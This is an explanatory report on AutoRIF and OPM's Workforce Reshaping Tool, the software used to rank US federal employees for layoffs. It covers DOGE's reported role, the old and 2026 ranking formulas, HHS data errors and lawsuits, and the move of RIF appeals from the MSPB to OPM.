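# AutoRIF and DOGE: software for carrying out US federal layoffs

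## What was reported about DOGE and AutoRIF

A reduction in force (RIF) is the formal procedure a US federal agency uses to lay off, demote or displace employees because it is cutting positions. Federal regulations set the order in which employees lose their jobs, based on type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings, so managers cannot freely choose whom to dismiss.

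AutoRIF, short for "Automated Reduction in Force", is a Defense Department program that applies RIF rules to personnel records and produces the ranking. In February 2025, Wired reported that engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk first led, were editing its code at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). By May, according to Reuters' *DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts* (2025), developers at OPM had finished a web version, renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT). OPM's account of the WRT's origin differs from Reuters'.

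### OPM and the two DOGE bodies

OPM is the federal government's central human resources agency. It writes the RIF rules, advises other agencies on how to follow them and, for a fee, runs RIFs for them.

The name DOGE covers several groups. President Trump created DOGE by executive order on January 20, 2025. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, as the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization to carry out DOGE's initiatives across the executive branch. In GAO's *DOGE* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also counts the teams that worked inside individual agencies as part of DOGE. For GAO's *Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), auditors identified 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office of the President between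 January 2025 and January 2026, some of them on loan to other agencies. So a "DOGE engineer" in a news story might have worked for the White House, for the agency whose systems he was changing, or for one while on loan to the other.

The temporary organization no longer exists. Its term ended on July 4, 2026, the date set in the executive order, and *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reported the formal shutdown. *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy* (Williams, 2026) reported that DOGE had in practice already shut down late in 2025. The wider US DOGE Service was still operating in August 2026, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. A Service official had told the site in April that the Service was adding staff. GAO noted in September 2026 that the order never called for the Service to end,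 and that its staff and the agency teams could continue working.

### AutoRIF before 2025

The Defense Department introduced AutoRIF around 2000. The earliest detailed description is in a 2003 audit by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, *Defense Civilian Personnel Data System Functionality and User Satisfaction*. AutoRIF was one of six modules in the personnel data system, which held the records of about 730,000 civilian employees. It could draw employee data from the system's database, or staff could type the data in. It helped staff keep track of employees, RIF actions and decisions about who was qualified for which job. The contractor Lockheed Martin maintained AutoRIF as a custom application.

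Seven of the nine Defense components that ran the personnel system used AutoRIF. The National Guard Bureau had evaluated the module and rejected it because its technicians come under specialized RIF procedures that made the program impractical. A program with one set of layoff rules built in is useful only for staff covered by those rules. The other component that didn't use it, the department's school system, wanted to try it in a live situation before deciding.

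Other agencies could also get AutoRIF, with OPM's help. In a planning guide that a web archive captured in 2008, OPM described it as a personal computer program that agencies could download from the Defense Department. It produced retention registers (ranked lists from which the lowest-ranked employees are released first), tenure listings and employee notices. The guide recommends using two or three computers, one for the employee database and the rest for the software. On a services page archived in 2009, OPM offered to set up AutoRIF for an agency, brief its staff, give on-site help and run mock RIFs to see how many people would be demoted or separated. In January 2017, OPM still listed AutoRIF among the subjects it would teach agency staff.

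OPM had therefore been handling AutoRIF for years before anyone from DOGE arrived, so its presence there in 2025 was not unusual. The new development was that people were rewriting the software.

Reuters reported that AutoRIF had seen little use in recent years and that agencies carried out most RIFs by hand, with human resources staff working through spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance. Two defects held the program back. At the Pentagon, it pulled records from the department's personnel system, but other agencies had no such connection and had to enter their employees' data manually, which is slow and invites mistakes. According to two of Reuters' sources, only one employee could work on a given RIF, a serious limitation when an agency wants to cut thousands of jobs.

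Reuters also noted that a Pentagon newsletter had called the program "clunky". The word comes from the Defense Civilian Personnel Advisory Service's *May 2020 DCHRMS Newsletter* (2020), which describes the original AutoRIF as "innovative at the time, though clunky by today's standards". According to the same article, a team under Kathleen Cranford, a human resources specialist, had already moved AutoRIF into the personnel data system in 2010, recreating all its functions and adding some new ones. (Auditors had listed it as a module of that system in 2003, so the team was probably rebuilding a loosely attached program, not connecting it for the first time.) Cranford later led the changes that followed the National Defense Authorization Act of 2016, which made employee performance the main factor in Defense Department RIFs. In 2020 Cranford was testing a move to a stand-alone platform.

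By 2025, "AutoRIF" could mean the old desktop program that OPM had helped agencies use or the Pentagon's much-altered descendant. The two would rank people differently because the 2016 changes applied only to the Defense Department. Reuters' description of a "decades-old Pentagon program" that had seen little recent use fits the desktop version better, but it is unclear from the article which one OPM's developers started from. If they started from the Pentagon's current version, they would have had to remove its performance-first ordering.

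### Wired's report of February 25, 2025

Wired's evidence was a set of screenshots. According to The New Republic's account, DOGE employees appeared to have gained access to AutoRIF's code within OPM's system and begun editing it. The screenshots pointed to Riccardo Biasini, a former Tesla engineer. A former government human resources employee told Wired that AutoRIF lists employees in order of their exposure to a layoff, and that OPM's guidance requires staff to confirm all the data manually, whatever automated system they use.

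This is decent evidence that someone was changing the code, but much weaker evidence of what the changes did. Nine days after the story came out, Kunkler (2025) wrote in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that it was still unclear how the engineers had modified AutoRIF. The changes could have been anything from tidying up old files to altering the order in which people lose their jobs, and the February reports do not show which.

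Some retellings of Wired's report went further. Raw Story's *DOGE updating government software to automate firing of federal workers* suggested that DOGE's access "could eliminate the requirement for manual intervention". But according to the former official, that requirement is in OPM's guidance to agencies, not in the program, so editing the code can't remove it. OPM could rewrite the guidance, or an agency could ignore it, but Wired reported neither.

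Wired's report that DOGE was working on the software for federal layoffs caused alarm partly because of its timing. The day after the story ran, according to Kunkler, the administration ordered every agency to submit a RIF plan, so the government was about to carry out many layoffs at once.

Biasini's formal position matters to who built the tool. The press called him a DOGE employee. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks executive branch appointees, cites a court filing in which OPM gives his title as senior advisor to its director and names him as the contact for the government-wide email system. On paper, he worked in the leadership of the agency whose code he was editing. He may also have held a second appointment, since some DOGE staff held White House posts while on loan to agencies.

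Accounts of the engineer's role differ. The Revolving Door Project, citing Wired, says he led the effort to edit AutoRIF, while The New Republic's summary describes him only as working on the code. The second account is safer to rely on, because his name in screenshots of a code project is good evidence that he worked on it but not of who gave the orders.

### The finished tool, and two accounts of its origin

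In early May 2025, as Musk was stepping back from DOGE, Reuters reported on a new version of AutoRIF, citing anonymous sources. Four sources said that developers at OPM, under DOGE's direction, had spent the previous few months building a more user-friendly web version that identifies layoff targets much faster than the manual process. Three said it had been renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool. Three also said that it addresses the old version's defects by letting several people work on the same layoff and letting staff upload employee data instead of typing it in. One said that OPM would hold demonstrations, run user tests and start adding users over the coming weeks.

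DOGE, OPM, the White House, the Pentagon and Musk did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. DOGE had not publicly confirmed the project, even though Reuters called it the only known result of DOGE's software modernization.

OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025) is dated April 30, about a week before the Reuters story. Federal agencies write these assessments when a system handles personal information. OPM calls the WRT "a new system" and "an OPM-developed application". Neither AutoRIF nor DOGE appears in the document. The contact is a program manager in Human Resources Solutions, the part of OPM that other agencies hire for help with their RIFs. According to the assessment, that office and the staff of OPM's chief information officer are responsible for developing and maintaining the tool.

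Both accounts almost certainly describe the same software, since the name, purpose, web access and data upload all match. However, Reuters' sources said that several people could work on a layoff together, while OPM describes a tool that keeps all employee data in the individual user's browser, with nothing stored centrally. Colleagues could still share the work by saving a session to a network drive and loading it again, which OPM says users can do, though this is more limited than the Reuters story might suggest.

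The two accounts of who built the software can both be true. Reuters' sources said the developers were at OPM and took direction from DOGE. If a DOGE engineer's formal post is senior advisor to OPM's director, software he writes in that post is "OPM-developed" in the ordinary bureaucratic sense. A privacy assessment is also a form about personal data. It covers legal authority, data sources, uses, retention and access, but not whose idea the software was or which older program it was based on.

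The word "new" is harder to reconcile with "an updated version". OPM may have meant only that the WRT was new to its inventory of systems, which would be enough to require an assessment. Or the developers may have studied AutoRIF and then written most of the code from scratch, while people close to the project kept calling it a revamp. According to the assessment, the WRT runs inside a larger OPM system, USADATA, which received its security authorization on November 13, 2024, two months before DOGE existed. That date probably isn't significant, because it applies to USADATA rather than to the WRT itself.

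Without the code, the evidence for a link between AutoRIF and the WRT is Reuters' anonymous sources, supported by Wired's screenshots. OPM neither confirmed nor denied the link in its assessment. The link matters to someone judging a layoff because, if the WRT inherited AutoRIF's ranking code, some of that code has been through two decades of real RIFs. If OPM wrote the code from scratch, the only assurance is the testing that OPM describes in its assessment.

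### Who has used it

In April 2025, OPM said it planned to use the WRT for its own RIFs, use it on behalf of agencies that hired OPM under interagency agreements, and share it with agencies that wanted to run their own RIFs. OPM did not name any agencies that would hire it or receive the tool.

Reuters doesn't name any agency that used the WRT either. Its article mentions that the Department of Veterans Affairs was preparing to eliminate some 80,000 jobs and that the Internal Revenue Service wanted to cut its payroll by 40%, but it gives these as examples of the layoffs under way when the tool was about to appear. They are not evidence that either agency used the tool, and it would be a mistake to assume that any particular RIF from 2025 or later was carried out with it.

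OPM should be able to list the agencies with WRT accounts, because each agency has to tell the USADATA team which employees need access, and OPM grants that access for a year at a time. OPM would not have the rankings the agencies produced, because each agency keeps its own files. Employees who want to know whether they were ranked with the WRT would have to ask the agency that ran the layoff.

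## How a layoff ranking is computed and what the software does

In the proposed rule it published in March, OPM (2026) estimated that a RIF can take up to 14 months from planning to completion. In the early months, agency staff decide which jobs to cut and which employees will compete with each other. They have to make these decisions before they can use the WRT to rank employees.

OPM changed the ranking formula in 2026. Under its final rule, *Reduction in Force* (2026), agencies use the old formula for layoff notices issued before September 2, 2026, and the new one for notices issued on or after that date.

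### The steps of a RIF

The agency first chooses which positions to cut. It needs a permitted reason, such as lack of work, a shortage of funds or a reorganization, but the regulations otherwise leave the choice to the agency's leaders.

The agency then defines the competitive area, the part of the organization within which employees compete to be kept. In *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, a memo to agency heads, OPM director Kupor (2026) explained that only the agency head or a designee at headquarters may approve an area. An area can be a unit or group of units on the official organizational chart, or a place such as a county or national park. The agency needs OPM's prior approval only if it creates or materially changes an area within 90 days before issuing notices.

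In *Public comment*, a submission for the Niskanen Center think tank, Menchaca (2026) warned that agencies could still draw areas around the people they want to remove. Human resources, finance and procurement offices often keep different charts of the same agency, and none of them has to match how managers run it day to day. Menchaca wanted OPM to require one source, the hierarchy used for the annual federal employee survey, and to ban manipulation explicitly. OPM's guidance tells agencies not to manipulate boundaries to target employees, but it still relies on the "official organizational chart", so the problem of conflicting charts remains.

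Next, human resources staff sort the jobs in the area into competitive levels, which are groups of interchangeable positions. Jobs in a level generally share a grade, occupational series, work schedule, qualification requirements and duties. Staff base the levels on official position descriptions, not on what individual employees can do. If a job is the only one in its level, cutting it releases the person who holds it, however good their ratings are.

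Staff or software then build a retention register for each level. Employees in the competitive service, whose jobs are filled through the standard open hiring process, go on a separate register from those in the excepted service, which hires outside that process. The new rule leaves several groups off both registers: employees in an initial probationary or trial period, temporary staff appointed for a year or less, and non-career appointees under Schedules C and G. An agency may let people in these groups go without ranking them, or keep them while releasing ranked employees.

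The agency releases employees from the bottom of the register, with some exceptions. It must protect certain employees who have recently returned from military service, and it may keep a lower-ranked employee if nobody else could take over the work within 90 days without undue interruption. The people released can therefore legitimately differ from those ranked lowest.

A released employee in the competitive service may have an assignment right to a job held by someone ranked lower. The job must be in the same competitive area, have the same type of work schedule and normally be no more than three grades below the old one. For a veteran with a service-connected disability rated at 30% or more, the limit is five grades. The employee must also be qualified, and human resources staff usually have to establish this with a structured interview, a work exercise or a similar assessment. The old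 rule had two versions of this right, "bump" and "retreat", which the new rule merges.

Each assignment displaces someone else, so cutting one job can affect several people. Menchaca cites a 1993 Congressional Budget Office report, which gave OPM's estimate that about two Defense Department employees were adversely affected for every job abolished.

Finally, the agency issues notices, generally at least 60 days before the layoff takes effect. An employee's standing is fixed on the day the notice arrives. If the agency later postpones the layoff, it doesn't have to rerun the ranking, but it must correct any errors it finds.

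### Layoffs without a ranking

An agency that abolishes every position in a competitive area within 180 days can skip the register and the assignment rights. According to Kupor, it must state in the notice that it did not rank the employee because it is abolishing every position in the area. Under the old rule, agencies closing an entire area still had to release people in order of standing.

OPM argued that building a full register in these cases wastes money because nobody in the area will keep a job there. That is reasonable if the area matches a real unit that is closing. But the exception makes the area's boundary more important, because an agency that draws it tightly around the jobs it wants to cut doesn't have to compare those employees with anyone. Someone judging a layoff should therefore check whether there was a ranking before asking which software produced it.

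### The old and new ranking rules

Since 1944, federal law has required RIF regulations to give "due effect" to tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. Congress did not specify a formula, so OPM writes one.

The old formula, set out in eCFR's *Retention Standing*, the online text of the regulation, sorts employees first by tenure group. Group I is mainly career employees, who typically have more than three years of service, while most permanent staff with less service are in group II. Within each group, veterans with a disability rating of 30% or more come first, then others with veterans' preference (including some relatives of veterans), then everyone else. Length of service affects rank only within those subgroups.

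Performance ratings change the service date. Under the calculation OPM described, a rating of 5 (outstanding) earns a credit of 20 years of extra service, a 4 earns 16 and a 3 (fully successful) earns 12. Staff add the credits for the last three ratings, divide by three and round up to a whole year. Someone rated 5, 4 and 3 gets (20 + 16 + 12) / 3 = 16 extra years. Three 5s add only eight years more than three 3s, and no rating can rank a person above someone in a higher tenure group or veterans' subgroup.

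Under the new formula, each employee gets a score:

Score = points for the last three ratings + veterans' preference points

A rating of 5 earns 7 points, a rating of 4 earns 5 points, a rating of 3 earns 3 points, and anything lower earns none. Veterans with a disability rating of 30% or more get 5 additional points, and others with veterans' preference get 3. The highest score ranks first. Tenure now matters only in a tie, when subgroup I (roughly the old group I) ranks ahead of subgroup II. If employees are still tied, the one with the earlier actual service date ranks higher.

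The ratings must come from the four years before the notice. If an employee has only two ratings, staff use the average of those two as the third. If an employee has only one, staff triple its points, so someone with a single 5 gets the full 21 points, more than a colleague with two 5s and a 4. An employee with no ratings gets the most common rating under the appraisal system for that job.

### One example under both rules

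Kupor's memo includes an example with six competitive service employees but gives only their new ranking. The old ranking in the table comes from applying the earlier formula to the same records and treating subgroup II as the old tenure group II.

| Employee | Tenure | Veterans' preference | Ratings | Actual service date | New score | New rank | Old adjusted date | Old rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
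| Rivera | I | None | 5, 5, 4 | Apr 2, 2018 | 19 | 1 | Apr 2, 1999 | 4 |
| Singh | I | Yes | 5, 4, 3 | Aug 15, 2013 | 18 | 2 | Aug 15, 1997 | 1 |
| Morgan | I | Yes | 5, 4, 3 | Jan 27, 2020 | 18 | 3 | Jan 27, 2004 | 2 |
| Taylor | II | Yes, 30%+ disability | 4, 4, 3 | Jul 10, 2023 | 18 | 4 | Jul 10, 2008 | 5 |
| Nguyen | II | Yes | 4, 4, 4 | Nov 6, 2023 | 18 | 5 | Nov 6, 2007 | 6 |
| Owens | I | None | 5, 5, 3 | May 12, 2016 | 17 | 6 | May 12, 1998 | 3 |

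If the agency cuts one of the six jobs, it releases Nguyen under the old rule and Owens under the new one. Under the old rule, Owens also ranks above Rivera, whose ratings are better. Rivera gets 19 years of credit for ratings and Owens gets 18, but Owens has almost two more years of actual service.

The new result is odd for a rule meant to put performance first, because Owens has the second-best ratings of the six. Without the veterans' points, Owens would rank second and Taylor would be released instead, so veterans' preference decides who loses the job in OPM's example.

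The competitive area can matter as much as the formula. Suppose Rivera and Singh worked in a separate competitive area and the agency cut one of their two jobs. Under the new rule, the agency would release Singh, even though Singh ranks second when all six employees compete.

### The dispute over the new rule

OPM's main argument is that the old ranking order let agencies lose strong performers while keeping weaker colleagues with more seniority. It also argued that the old procedures were slow, expensive and so complex that mistakes were likely. It cited as a precedent the Defense Department, which has ranked employees by performance first since 2017. Congress removed the requirement to do so in 2021, but the department kept the practice. OPM cited the department's belief that the practice helps readiness and performance, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results would be.

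Civil Service Strong, a coalition run by the legal group Democracy Forward, urged OPM to withdraw the proposal. It argued that service dates and veterans' status are hard to manipulate, while ratings depend on the supervisor, the appraisal system and whether employees can get a bad rating reviewed. It also objected to leaving probationary employees out of the ranking, because the proposal already had a method for people with missing ratings.

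The coalition's other major objection was that the rule reduces veterans' preference to a few extra points. A rating of 5 earns four points more than a 3, so one such gap outweighs the ordinary three-point preference. In the example, Rivera, who has no preference, outranks four people who do. This looks like the most serious legal objection because, by OPM's own summary, the statute gives veterans whose performance isn't unacceptable a right to be retained ahead of other competing employees. OPM maintains that the added points satisfy that requirement. Menchaca thinks OPM's reading of "due effect" is sound but concedes that the statute is ambiguous and expects litigation.

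Menchaca supported most of the proposal, including the performance-first ranking, which should be quicker to calculate and easier for employees to follow. The Partnership for Public Service's *OPM's proposed reduction in force rule* also supported the emphasis on ratings but raised questions about how it would work alongside OPM's changes to appraisals and appeals.

The formula works well only if ratings differ between employees. In 2024, 43% of employees below the senior level received the top rating, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. OPM has since moved to restrict high ratings. Kupor (2026), in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate*, announced that OPM could enforce a standard distribution of ratings starting August 6. In September, OPM set the cap on high ratings at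 40%, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026).

Menchaca had warned that restrictions like these could bunch ratings at 3 instead of 5. Ratings had bunched before. In 1952 a Senate committee found that over 99% of federal employees were rated "Satisfactory", so performance had almost no effect on layoffs. If everyone in a competitive level has three 3s, the new rule sorts them by veterans' preference, then tenure subgroup, then service date, which is close to the old order with the first two factors swapped.

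Civil Service Strong was more worried that managers would use ratings to push out particular people. OPM replied in the final rule, quoted in FedManager's *OPM Releases New Guidance as It Plans to Take Over Certain Employee Appeals*, that it had taken steps to make ratings accurate and had built in safeguards against manipulation. But a quota can distort ratings even when every manager is honest, because a supervisor with more excellent employees than high ratings to give has to mark some of them down. Under the new formula, a drop from 5 to 3 subtracts four points, enough to move Rivera from first place to last in the example.

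### What the WRT does

OPM's April 2025 privacy assessment lists 32 pieces of information that users upload for each employee, including names, job titles, salaries, work locations and security clearance levels. The items that matter most for the ranking are the competitive area, competitive level code, tenure group, veterans' preference, service computation date, and performance ratings with their dates. Because users upload the competitive area and level code, people decide who competes with whom before the WRT ranks anyone.

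The user then takes the data through "all rounds of the RIF competition", and the WRT produces the retention registers. OPM doesn't define the rounds in the assessment, but they probably consist of releasing employees from each competitive level and then searching for other jobs they have a right to. The WRT could narrow that search by grade, work schedule and standing, but none of the 32 fields records which other jobs a person is qualified to do, so human resources staff would have to judge that.

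When an agency runs the tool itself, the data and the calculations stay in the user's browser. If it hires OPM to run the layoff, it gives OPM the employee data, and OPM sends back the saved session files and registers.

OPM's cost estimates suggest how much work such a tool can save. For a competitive area of 100 people under the old rule, OPM estimated that checking and correcting employee records took two hours per person and cost $20,000 in total, while creating the register took 20 hours and cost $2,000. The tool automates the second, cheaper task, which helps when an agency is laying off thousands of people.

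OPM's account of how the WRT works is more believable than some press accounts, which called the software an AI tool. OPM states that the WRT uses no artificial intelligence and follows "a fixed set of business rules" that match the RIF regulation. OPM made the statement about AI in response to a question on the privacy form about searching for predictive patterns, so that statement alone could be a narrow denial. The description of fixed rules is broader, and it fits the task because both ranking formulas need only arithmetic and sorting. AutoRIF was doing this kind of work around 2000.

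The assessment does not describe the code in Wired's screenshots or other software an agency might use earlier, for example to choose which positions to cut.

The tool's fixed rules may be out of date now that the regulation has changed. OPM wrote the assessment 16 months before the new formula took effect and does not appear to have published an updated one. Kupor's September 2026 memo gave agencies detailed instructions for building registers but did not mention the WRT. OPM may have updated the tool without announcing it, since code changes go through a standard release process. The old data fields contain most of what the new formula needs, but none is specifically for probationary status, so staff might have to remove probationary employees before uploading the file.

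Anyone with access to the WRT can check which formula it uses by entering OPM's six example employees in one competitive level. Under the new rule, Owens should rank last. If Nguyen ranks last, the tool is still using the old rule, and the agency should not rely on it for a notice issued on or after September 2, 2026.

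## Where errors enter and who can catch them

### The critics and OPM's reply

Kunkler worried that workers would be unable to find out why they had lost their jobs. She argued that there is often no way to learn what data an automated decision tool used or how it weighed them. A worker who can't examine the tool, or an outside audit of it, will struggle to show that a decision was illegal. She added that the data may be wrong or reflect past discrimination, and that the layoff notices sent by March 2025 did not make clear whether an agency had used such a tool. She wanted Congress to ban these tools from employment decisions unless they come with outside testing, disclosure to workers and human review.

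Kunkler was writing about automated tools in general, including large language models, and part of her argument doesn't fit the kind of software OPM describes. The ranking formula is public, and employees can calculate their own scores by hand. Fixed rules also don't learn from past decisions, although a biased supervisor's low rating still counts directly in the score. Her points about disclosure and testing fit better. Kupor's checklist for notices doesn't include the software an agency used. OPM says in its privacy assessment that it tests the WRT rigorously, but it gives no results there and mentions no outside audit.

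Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Reuters that if an agency automates bad assumptions, "the scale of the error becomes far greater than an individual could undertake". Fixed rules carry this risk because a mistake in one line of code would recur in every register. A repeated mistake is easier to find and undo than a thousand separate typing errors, but someone has to compare registers from different agencies, and each agency keeps its own.

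Nick Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Reuters that if the tool works, agencies will be able to remove "a massive number" of employees. That concern would apply even if every ranking were correct. But the tool alone may save less time than his comment suggests. OPM estimates that checking the records for a RIF takes ten times as many hours as building the register, so an agency that wants to go much faster has to cut back on checking.

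OPM defends the software by arguing that people make mistakes too. Staff working by hand have to apply intricate rules to hundreds of records and then trace who displaces whom. OPM built the WRT to ease that work and help agencies stay within the law. The argument is convincing for arithmetic and sorting, but the software doesn't help with mistakes that are already in the records. In its privacy assessment, OPM lists the risk that inaccurate data will produce inaccurate results.

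### Wrong personnel data

The best-documented example comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which sent layoff notices to about 10,000 employees on April 1, 2025. Seven former employees sued in June under the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets people claim damages if an agency harms them by relying on inaccurate records. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), all seven allege that HHS listed ratings lower than the ones they had received.

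The last column of the table applies the 2026 formula to the same ratings.

| Part of HHS | Ratings on the notice | Ratings according to the employee | Service credit lost, old rule | Points lost, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and Families | 3, 5, 5 | None below 4 | 2 years | 2 to 4 |
| Children and Families | 3, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 years | 4 |
| Children and Families | 3, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 years | 4 |
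| Food and Drug Administration | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 (rounded) | 8 years | 12 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 1 year | 2 |
| Centers for Disease Control | 5, 3, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 years | 4 |
| Centers for Disease Control | 5, 3, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 2 years | 4 |

All three people from Children and Families had the same false sequence, and so did both people from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Separate typing errors would be unlikely to produce this repetition. A person or program may have filled in a 3 wherever one year's rating was missing, but that is a guess. It is also impossible to tell from seven people who chose to sue how many of the 10,000 notices were wrong.

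An HHS spokesman blamed inaccurate data from the department's "multiple, siloed HR divisions". According to the complaint, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone has more than 30 systems holding records on the same employees. Ratings are stored in different systems across HHS and don't transfer to the department's main personnel system, so staff have to retrieve them manually.

An agency using the WRT would also have to extract data from its own systems and combine them into a file to upload. The WRT then checks that the data are properly formatted. A false rating of 3 would pass this check because it is properly formatted.

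OPM's own records may be no more reliable. OPM named HRLinks, its core personnel system, as one source of the data it would load into the WRT for its own layoffs. It was seeking to replace HRLinks and other old systems, and the plaintiffs quote it as writing that these systems "do not reliably validate or audit changes" and often spread incorrect data from one record to another.

It is harder to show that anyone lost a job because of the wrong ratings. HHS told several of the plaintiffs that it was separating everyone in their competitive area. If so, nobody in the area was competing to stay, and a correct rating would not have saved their jobs. The plaintiffs reply that false ratings made whole offices look weak, which made those offices more likely to be cut, but they offer this "on information and belief", which means they don't yet have proof.

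Their evidence about location is stronger. One employee on a Washington-based team worked from home in California because of a disability. She believes HHS cut her because its records wrongly placed her in its San Francisco office, which it was closing. Only one other person in her actual office received a notice, and that person's duty station was also in a regional office that HHS closed.

In January 2026, Judge Beryl Howell largely refused to dismiss *Jackson v. Kennedy*. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so she did not find that the records were wrong. To win, the plaintiffs must show that HHS relied on inaccurate records, that this caused them to lose their jobs, and that the department acted intentionally or willfully. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing.

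No known evidence links these layoffs to AutoRIF or the WRT, and HHS sent the notices about a month before Reuters reported that the WRT was nearing release. The case helps explain how bad records affect a RIF, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the software.

### A competitive area drawn around people

Software would not detect the manipulation Menchaca warned about, because staff supply the competitive area and the ranking within it can be correct even if the area has been manipulated. Signs of manipulation are an area that matches no real unit, close colleagues in the same job who fall outside it, or a boundary that changed shortly before the layoff notices.

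The HHS plaintiffs point to some of these signs. The department's list of competitive areas appears to date from April 22, 2025, three weeks after the notices. One notice gave an area that wasn't on the list. Two plaintiffs' notices gave no competitive level, and two others had codes that HHS had not published. Manipulation could explain these discrepancies, but so could poor record-keeping, and the list might have existed internally before it was published.

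The complaint also describes how people can escape a layoff before employees are ranked. On March 21, a liaison to DOGE asked the FDA's technology office which staff supported "mission critical" systems and wanted an update that afternoon. The head of information security answered without consulting the office's other leaders. According to the plaintiffs, the people he named, including himself, appear to have kept their jobs, while others in the office lost theirs.

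### A rule coded wrongly

There is no documented case of the WRT misapplying a rule, but outsiders have had little chance to find one. A coding mistake would have the same effect on everyone with the same characteristics, such as all disabled veterans or all employees with a missing rating. An auditor should therefore recalculate the unusual cases first.

A program that stores only whole numbers would get half points wrong. Under the new formula, for example, someone with only two ratings, a 3 and a 2, has 3 + 0 + 1.5 = 4.5 points. Exact ties can also lead to mistakes. Kupor explains that if two employees match on every factor, the agency may release either one. But a sorted list still places one below the other, and if the program breaks ties by name or employee number, staff could mistake an arbitrary order for a required one.

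### A check skipped for speed

On October 10, 2025, during a government shutdown, HHS sent layoff notices to about 1,760 employees when it had meant to send 982, so about 44% of the notices were mistakes. The department's human resources chief, Thomas Nagy, gave a federal court these figures and blamed data discrepancies and processing errors, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS said ‘data discrepancies and processing errors’ led to RIF* (2025). The government had first told the court that it had sent between 1,100 and 1,200, NOTUS (2025) reported, so it apparently did not know how many it had sent. Nagy stated in *Declaration of Thomas J. Nagy Jr* (2025) that HHS had withdrawn more notices by October 20, leaving 954.

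Most of the mistaken notices probably went to the CDC. The union local at its Atlanta headquarters, relying on reports from members, counted more than 1,300 notices there, about 700 of them wrong, according to Government Executive (2025). (The administration later rescinded its shutdown layoff policy in a settlement with unions, Heckman (2026), in *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*, reported.)

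FedScoop reported that an HHS official called the CDC mistake a "coding error", which could equally mean faulty software or a wrong office code in a spreadsheet. No link between this mistake and the WRT is known either. Whatever the cause, comparing the number of notices with the number of planned layoffs before the notices went out would have exposed the problem.

HHS also rushed in April, although it delayed the notices so that staff could "triple check" the data over a weekend. A joint memo from OPM and the White House budget office required agencies to confirm that they had reviewed their personnel data, but the deadline was April 14, two weeks after HHS had sent its notices. The department told some employees to contact a person who had died the year before. Under HHS's approach, the people who lose their jobs have to find the mistakes. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that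 reviewing cuts in advance "takes too long and you lose political momentum", and that the plan had always been to reinstate about 20% of those cut.

### What employees can see and correct

The agency is supposed to catch errors first. Before using the WRT, users must affirm that their agency has "reasonably verified" the data, and OPM encourages them to run through the RIF several times. Employees can ask to see and correct their own records, but they aren't notified when someone loads those records into the tool. OPM says employees "should know" to contact their supervisor or human resources office.

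The layoff notice is often the first chance to spot a mistake. It must give the employee's competitive area and level, veterans' and tenure subgroups, service date, last three ratings and relative standing. The HHS plaintiffs found the false ratings because their notices listed them.

An employee who receives a layoff notice may inspect the full register, including names, and any other register that could affect their assignment rights, though privacy law can limit what the agency shows them. Employees who haven't received a notice don't have this right, but they can file a freedom of information request. This makes it hard for staff or their union to check a ranking before the agency acts on it. If the agency is abolishing the whole area, there is only an unranked list of employees to inspect.

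An agency that discovers an error must correct it and adjust the layoff to match the employee's proper standing. But restoring one employee can require laying off the next-lowest-ranked one instead, which gives agencies a reason not to search closely for errors. They must keep the layoff records for at least two years.

### Appeals move from the MSPB to OPM

Until recently, an employee who believed the agency had broken the RIF rules could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a separate agency that hears federal employment disputes. For notices issued on or after September 2, 2026, the appeal goes to OPM.

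| | Appeal to the MSPB | Appeal to OPM |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Administrative judge | OPM adjudicator |
| Hearing | If the employee requests one | Only if the written record can't settle a material dispute |
| Final review | Three-member board | OPM, whose director can reopen decisions |
| Appeal to a court | Federal Circuit | None |

An employee has 30 days from the date the layoff takes effect to appeal. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*, the employee must prove that the agency broke a rule and that this caused the layoff or denied them a materially better outcome. An appeal over a wrong rating therefore fails if the corrected score would still have been too low to change the outcome. Neither side can use discovery to demand documents or testimony from the other, but the agency must hand over its record of the layoff, including the register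 and the documents behind the competitive area.

OPM has published conflicting advice about union grievances. In its appeals FAQ, it says employees cannot challenge a RIF through a union grievance. But in the guidance attached to Kupor's memo, it says employees whose union contract covers RIFs generally must use the grievance procedure. Someone who follows the memo could miss the deadline for appealing to OPM.

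OPM gives cost, speed and consistency as its reasons for the change. In its proposed rule on appeals, OPM (2026) argued that Congress never required the MSPB to hear these cases, since the board's authority came from OPM's own regulations. It also argued that the burden of appeals had discouraged agencies from using RIFs as widely as one would expect. In an August guide, OPM (2026) set itself a target of 120 days for a first decision and noted that the MSPB had resolved only 55.8% of its 2025 cases in that time. That comparison is between OPM's target and the board's actual results across all kinds of cases.

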